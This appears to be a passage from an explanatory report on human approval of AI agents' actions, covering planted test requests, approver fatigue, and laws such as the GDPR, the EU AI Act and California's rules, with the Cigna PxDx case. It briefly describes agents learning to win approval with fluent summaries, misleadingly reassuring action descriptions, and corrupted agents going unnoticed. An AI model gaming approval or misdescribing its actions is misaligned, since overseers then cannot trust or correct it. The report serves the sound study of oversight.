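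Passing one test is also weak evidence that a person will pass later ones. In a typical test about 10% of employees clicked, but after eight months 56% had clicked at least once.

The training may have done so little because few people read it. Employees closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the type of page, and completed the training in only 24%. Those who had finished an interactive exercise were less likely to fail later, although they may already have been more careful people. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), as described by Ho and colleagues, found that trained employees did no better than those who received only emails warning of consequences for failing again. Training may help only by reminding people that phishing exists.

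Feedback can even make people more likely to repeat a mistake. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 phishing tests at a large university. Of employees who clicked in one test, 20% clicked in the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. But clicking and seeing the training page still seemed to raise the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because people learned that clicking had no bad consequences. Training pages that used an emotional or rule-of-thumb message, or that urged people to report suspicious emails, could largely remove this effect.

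For an approval prompt, a short message right after the approver answers seems best: "This was a test. The refund would have gone to an account this customer has never used. If you see this again, choose Refuse." It takes five seconds to read and includes the fact the approver overlooked.

Staff should know that tests occur but not when. UC San Diego Health did this and assured employees that their results wouldn't affect their jobs. EU rules are stricter for airport screeners, who must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they fall below a minimum score. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people try to score well on it. An approver worried about missing a test could refuse anything slightly odd. The harmless twins would reveal this, but it is better not to create the incentive, at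 least until the shop knows that its screen gives people a fair chance.

### Testing escalations

Planted requests can also test whether questions reach the right person. The shop could send the developer a request that legal counsel should decide. The correct answer is "not mine to decide", so either allowing or refusing the request counts as a failure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* similarly treats refusing an action that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, and recommends raising the matter with the person whose decision it is.

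For real escalations, the shop can track four things:

| Measure | How to count it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share that reach the decision owner first time | Compare the first recipient with the staff schedule for that day | The routing table may name the wrong owner, so checking against the table alone isn't enough |
| Time to decision | Record the median and the slowest tenth | Leaving out requests that expired makes the wait look shorter |
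| Share passed on | Count clicks on "not mine to decide" | A share near zero can mean good routing or people deciding things they shouldn't |
| Whether approvers can explain a decision | Ask about a few approvals the next day | People can invent a plausible reason afterwards |

For the last measure, the shop might ask the approver what the action changed, why that was acceptable and what would have led them to refuse. It should compare the facts in the answers with those on the approval screen. Someone who approved deleting 41,200 accounts and remembers only "some cleanup" probably didn't weigh the decision, though people also forget things they have read. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also asking questions during approval, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" That would be tiresome for a typo fix but reasonable for a permanent deletion.

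These measures can conflict. If counsel starts answering in two minutes instead of forty, the shop should check the catch rate before celebrating.

### Whether approving wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but must still step in when something unusual happens. An approver who no longer writes database scripts may gradually lose the ability to spot problems in them.

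They also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training an agent, a tired approver who accepts any fluent summary rewards the agent for writing fluent summaries. The agent could then get better at winning approval without becoming safer.

The evidence for the first step is mixed. People do seem to pay less attention to repeated prompts, but much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite on lost skill comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from developers' own accounts. A lasting loss of skill among people who approve agents' actions is plausible, but it is an extrapolation. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan they have to keep in their heads.

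Four of its remedies bear directly on approval prompts:

| Remedy | What it involves | Evidence from work with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Missed tests lead to a break, a different task or retraining | Anthropic measured approvers this way but didn't test whether it improves them |
| Rotation | People alternate between approving and other work, including the same work without AI | No direct test |
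| Role assignment | Approvers have the expertise to judge the work | Indirect and mixed: skilled programmers found more faults in an agent's code, but IT professionals were no better at noticing corrupted agents |
| Role separation | Approvers don't benefit from the approval | Indirect: language models playing reviewers made more errors under pressure from a superior |

Mitchell and colleagues include planted errors, rotation and role separation in an inventory that still needs evaluation. These measures are appealing partly because they don't rely on people noticing their own fatigue.

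Turan argues that attention is limited, which suggests that the shop should instead start by cutting the number of decisions, before trying to keep people alert through all of them. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since their inventory includes limiting what needs approval and reviewing related actions in batches.

Cutting prompts first makes sense. Suppose a filter reduces 1,000 requests with 5 harmful ones to 50 requests with 4. Harmful requests then make up 8% of what the approver sees instead of 0.5%, which is common enough that people keep expecting them. But the approver also sees less of the agent's ordinary work and gets less practice. Occasional planted requests and some work without the agent could make up for that, with far less work for the approver than 950 extra prompts.

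### When to redesign or remove a prompt

The shop should set its thresholds before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. The first threshold is the catch rate at which a prompt covers its cost. Under the rule for asking, this rate is the cost of the prompt divided by the expected loss without it. If installing a certain kind of software has an expected loss of $1 and each prompt costs 40 cents in time and attention, the prompt is worthwhile only if the approver catches more than 40% of harmful requests.

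| Planted requests caught | 95% interval | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% | Keep the prompt |
| 9 of 30 | 17% to 48% | Redesign the screen and test again |
| 3 of 30 | 3% to 26% | Remove the prompt unless a redesign does much better |

If the shop removes an approval prompt, it can allow the action when the possible loss is small, and otherwise forbid it, contain it or send it to an automated reviewer.

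The pattern of errors shows what to redesign. If approvers refuse harmful and harmless requests about equally often, the screen probably lacks a fact they need. If they catch deletions but miss data leaks, the preview of data leaving the shop needs improvement. If they catch fewer harmful requests after 30 prompts, a daily limit on prompts is likely to help more than a new layout. And if they answer several misrouted questions instead of choosing "not mine to decide", the shop should correct the routing table and make that button easier to find.

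For the customer deletion, the first threshold is a catch rate of 2%, where a $20 question pays for itself against an expected loss of $1,000. Even Anthropic's testers exceeded that rate. But a prompt that is worth asking can still be a poor safeguard, so the shop needs a second threshold based on the loss it will accept after asking. If that is $100, the approver has to catch at least 90% of harmful requests.

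Catching 24 of 30 planted requests doesn't show that the approver catches at least 90% of such requests. Even with a perfect record, the shop would need 29 planted requests to show this, because someone who catches exactly 90% has about a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row (0.9²⁹). Until it has that evidence, the shop should disable the inactive accounts and let customers restore them, instead of permanently deleting them on one person's approval.

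## What laws and official guidance require of the person who approves

The law requires a person to take part in some decisions, so a business can't always remove an approval prompt, even if testing shows that it catches too few mistakes to be worth keeping. Just clicking "approve" rarely meets this requirement. But most of these laws cover decisions about people, such as refusing someone a job or a loan, so they don't apply to many of an agent's actions.

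| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Is a click enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | In force | Automated decisions with serious effects on a person | No |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | In force | Much the same decisions | No, but the Act barely defines what is |
| California's rules on automated decisions | In force, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 | Decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare | No |
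| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | High-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants | Only if the person is competent, trained and able to refuse |
| Framework for agentic AI (Singapore) | Voluntary | Any agent an organisation uses | No |

### Which of the shop's actions the rules cover

If the shop's agent deletes old log files, none of the four laws in the table requires anyone to approve the deletion. Only Singapore's voluntary framework deals with that kind of action.

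Customer accounts are personal data, but deleting one that nobody has used for a year will rarely affect its owner as seriously as losing a job, though it might if the account held a large prepaid balance. These rules would clearly apply if the shop used the same agent to screen job applicants or decide who may pay by instalments.

Other duties still apply when a deletion goes wrong. Under the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, accidentally destroying personal data counts as a breach. The organisation normally has to report it to the regulator within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. So a European shop that wrongly deleted the 1,300 accounts with open orders could have to report the breach, even though no rule required it to get anyone's approval first. A legal hold also binds the shop whether a person, a script or an agent deletes the records.

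### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The best-known example of an approval that may have been little more than a click comes from the American health insurer Cigna. Insurers can refuse to pay for a test they consider medically unnecessary, but a doctor generally has to make that judgement. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported that a Cigna program called PxDx picked out claims where the test didn't match the diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

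At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, they would take 20,000 hours, or roughly ten doctors working for a year. The speed doesn't show how many denials were wrong, since a mismatch between two codes may sometimes be enough to decide a claim. But the doctor's signature adds nothing in those cases, and 1.2 seconds is too short to open a patient's file in the rest.

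Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. A spokesperson gave the same explanation in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. That explanation is a reasonable defence of automatic approvals, but it doesn't show what the doctors contributed to the denials.

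Cigna's doctors also had time targets for other reviews. A follow-up investigation, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, describes dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance and two to five minutes for most drug requests. A former Cigna doctor said colleagues had complained that they couldn't do these cases well in four minutes. Doctors who are fully qualified and have full authority to disagree may still not have enough time to find a reason to do so.

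Two members of Cigna health plans sued the company in California in 2023, alleging, according to The Hospitalist, that it had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. The plans' terms left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director, and the judge found that the members had plausibly alleged that Cigna broke those terms by letting PxDx decide instead. The judge was ruling only on whether the complaint was adequate, and didn't decide how the doctors had actually worked.

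A California law in effect since January 2025 allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, so signing a batch of denials without opening the files would not meet the standard.

### Meaningful involvement in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them and is based "solely" on automated processing. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

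Companies can't avoid Article 22's limits on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve" on everything. The European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) rule out "fabricating human involvement" for this purpose. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

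A European insurer whose doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial would almost certainly fail this test. Its denials would count as automated decisions. They could still be legal, but the insurer would need one of the exceptions and would owe patients the safeguards that come with it.

Human approval at the end of a process may also come too late to stop an earlier step from counting as an automated decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation might count as the decision if the approver nearly always follows it, but this would extend the ruling, which concerned a score that one company passed to another.

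In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use. The proposal concerns when organisations may automate a decision, not what counts as human involvement.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with looser rules, and these took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, as long as they tell the person about the decision, let them comment on or contest it, and provide human intervention if asked. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

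Under the UK Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does little to define "meaningful", beyond requiring organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what does or doesn't count. A click made without thought is hard to call meaningful, but the Act leaves much more room for argument than the European guidelines do.

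### California's three conditions

California's rules are more precise about what the reviewer must do. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) sets out three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*, a law firm's guide for employers, concludes that businesses can't avoid the rules through nominal human review.

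An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helped a person to decide. After public comments, the agency limited the final rules to decisions made without human involvement. A company must therefore notify people, explain the decision on request and, in many cases, let them opt out, unless its reviewer does more than rubber-stamp the decision. This gives companies a strong reason to review decisions properly, or at least to appear to.

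Real review could be expensive. According to the National Law Review, the work is likely to fall on relatively senior staff, because they have the authority to change decisions. They are also likely to have the longest queues.

Letting people appeal to a human reviewer is another way to avoid offering the opt-out. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* quotes the requirement that this reviewer know how to interpret the output and have the authority to change the decision.

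California's three conditions cover most of what makes an approval a real decision, but they don't directly address whether the reviewer can refuse without being penalized. A doctor reprimanded for missing a time target might still formally meet all three.

The agency also removed insurance from its list of significant decisions to make the rules simpler to implement, so claim denials like Cigna's would probably fall outside them.

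### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act regulates the design of a system as well as its use, but its rules on human oversight don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the most consequential change in the package. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, sets two new dates:

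- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring, education, public benefits and policing.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many agents will probably lose this exemption because developers update them so often.

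The Act doesn't treat agents as a separate case. An agent can be high-risk when it ranks job applicants but normally isn't when it deletes log files.

Article 14 mainly binds the company that provides the system. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The shop's original prompt would make the output very hard to interpret. An agent that its user couldn't stop from a phone, like the one that deleted Summer Yue's emails, might not meet the requirement for a safe stop.

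Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a weak requirement, because awareness doesn't necessarily change what people do. In Li and colleagues' experiment, most attacks went unnoticed despite the general disclaimer, but a provider might still argue that a warning on the screen is enough.

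The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a security camera, is stricter. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because reviewers can confirm each other's mistakes, as Citibank's three reviewers did by email. But the requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law treats it as disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas could do great harm.

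Article 26(2) requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. The shop's routing table has a similar purpose. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires these organisations to monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and suspend its use if it may present a risk.

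Organisations may find it easy to appear to meet these duties. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that assume an organisational chart proves they have human oversight. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person has the training or time to use it. Records of training, workload and results on planted test requests would be much better evidence.

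Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or review time. If a trained employee with the power to refuse approves everything in two seconds, a regulator could reasonably argue that the oversight isn't effective, but the organisation could show that it had assigned a suitable person. The Commission has to publish guidelines on applying both articles, and a clear position on such cases would help.

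### Singapore's advice on agents

Singapore's framework is the only one of the five written specifically for agents. The government launched it in January 2026 as guidance for organisations, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The revised version, released in May, is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. It also recommends asking for approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database unrelated to its task. The shop's cleanup would qualify even if the database contained no personal data.

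Approval requests should be short and clear about the risk, and approvers need enough expertise to evaluate the action. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written reason for either decision, so that approving takes as much effort as refusing. If no approver is reachable, the system should deny the action.

IMDA also advises organisations to audit their reviewers. A low rate of refusals or changes, or very short response times, may indicate rubber-stamping. These figures are easy to collect and would have drawn attention to reviews lasting 1.2 seconds. But they have the same weakness as approval rates, and someone can make the refusal rate look better by refusing a few harmless requests. IMDA's suggested audit methods don't include planted requests.

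One of the framework's examples shows how hard it is to explain an action well. CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent, proposes a command that copies a database into a compressed backup file. It describes this as "a read-only operation" that won't modify the original database. But the filename contains only the database's name and the date, so a second backup on the same day would overwrite the first. By default, the command can also lock tables while it copies them, which could leave customers waiting to save changes. The explanation reads well but doesn't tell the approver about either effect.

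### Who takes the blame

The AI Act, the GDPR and California's rules impose their duties and fines on organisations. None of them makes an employee personally liable just for approving something carelessly. The FCA likewise fined Citigroup's trading firm for the $444 billion order.

An employer can still dismiss the approver, a professional body can investigate one who is a doctor or lawyer, and criminal law can apply if someone dies. If a system causes harm, how closely the approver followed the provider's instructions will also matter, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

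In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can bear the moral and legal responsibility even if they had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation and the company behind it.

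One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the blame fell on them. Like the light, the shop's original prompt showed a command but not its effect, and the shop's developer could have been blamed in the same way.

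Sometimes the operator has also been careless. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving. It had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and its own system didn't alert the driver to an obstacle. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging the company.

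An organisation can reduce this unfairness by logging the approver's decision along with the screen they saw, the number of prompts they had already answered and the time they had. An investigator can then tell a careless approval from one that nobody could have got right.

### Whether the law should require a person at all

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. These policies restrict fully automated decisions, let officials overrule the algorithm, or demand "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can catch the algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that the evidence mostly contradicts this.

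Requiring people to oversee an algorithm can do harm if they can't do so effectively. Their presence makes a flawed system look safe, so a government may adopt an algorithm that it would otherwise have had to reject. When the algorithm causes harm, officials and suppliers can blame the employee who failed to correct it. On this view, a better approval screen could also do harm if it helped to justify using an agent for a task it shouldn't be given.

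Green would require a government agency, before using an algorithm, to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

This rightly puts the burden on the agency, which chooses the system, rather than on the person at the screen, who usually doesn't. It would also have quickly exposed an arrangement like Cigna's, since nobody could produce good evidence that a doctor can judge a patient's case in 1.2 seconds. Requiring evidence would also work for a private business deleting its own records, though public approval would be harder to apply there. The business could use planted requests to produce the evidence.

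There are still good reasons to keep a legal duty to involve a person. Investigators, courts and customers can ask that person what they knew and why they approved the action, and compare the answer with the record. A person can also refuse something that no rule anticipated, as a few of Anthropic's testers did with commands that the automated reviewer allowed. Green's proposal also does not require removing people from decisions once there is evidence that they help.

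The right to appeal to a person is probably the most valuable part of these laws. Someone who appeals can supply a fact that the first reviewer never saw, such as a missing diagnosis, and the new reviewer knows that somebody thinks the decision is wrong. Both make an error easier to find than in a batch of routine denials.

But most people don't appeal. In a document obtained by ProPublica, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would challenge a PxDx denial. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and 5% of the 1,000 people appeal. Even if people wrongly denied were ten times as likely to appeal as the others, only about 17 of the 50 errors would reach a second reviewer. The insurer would have to reopen unchallenged decisions to find the other 33.
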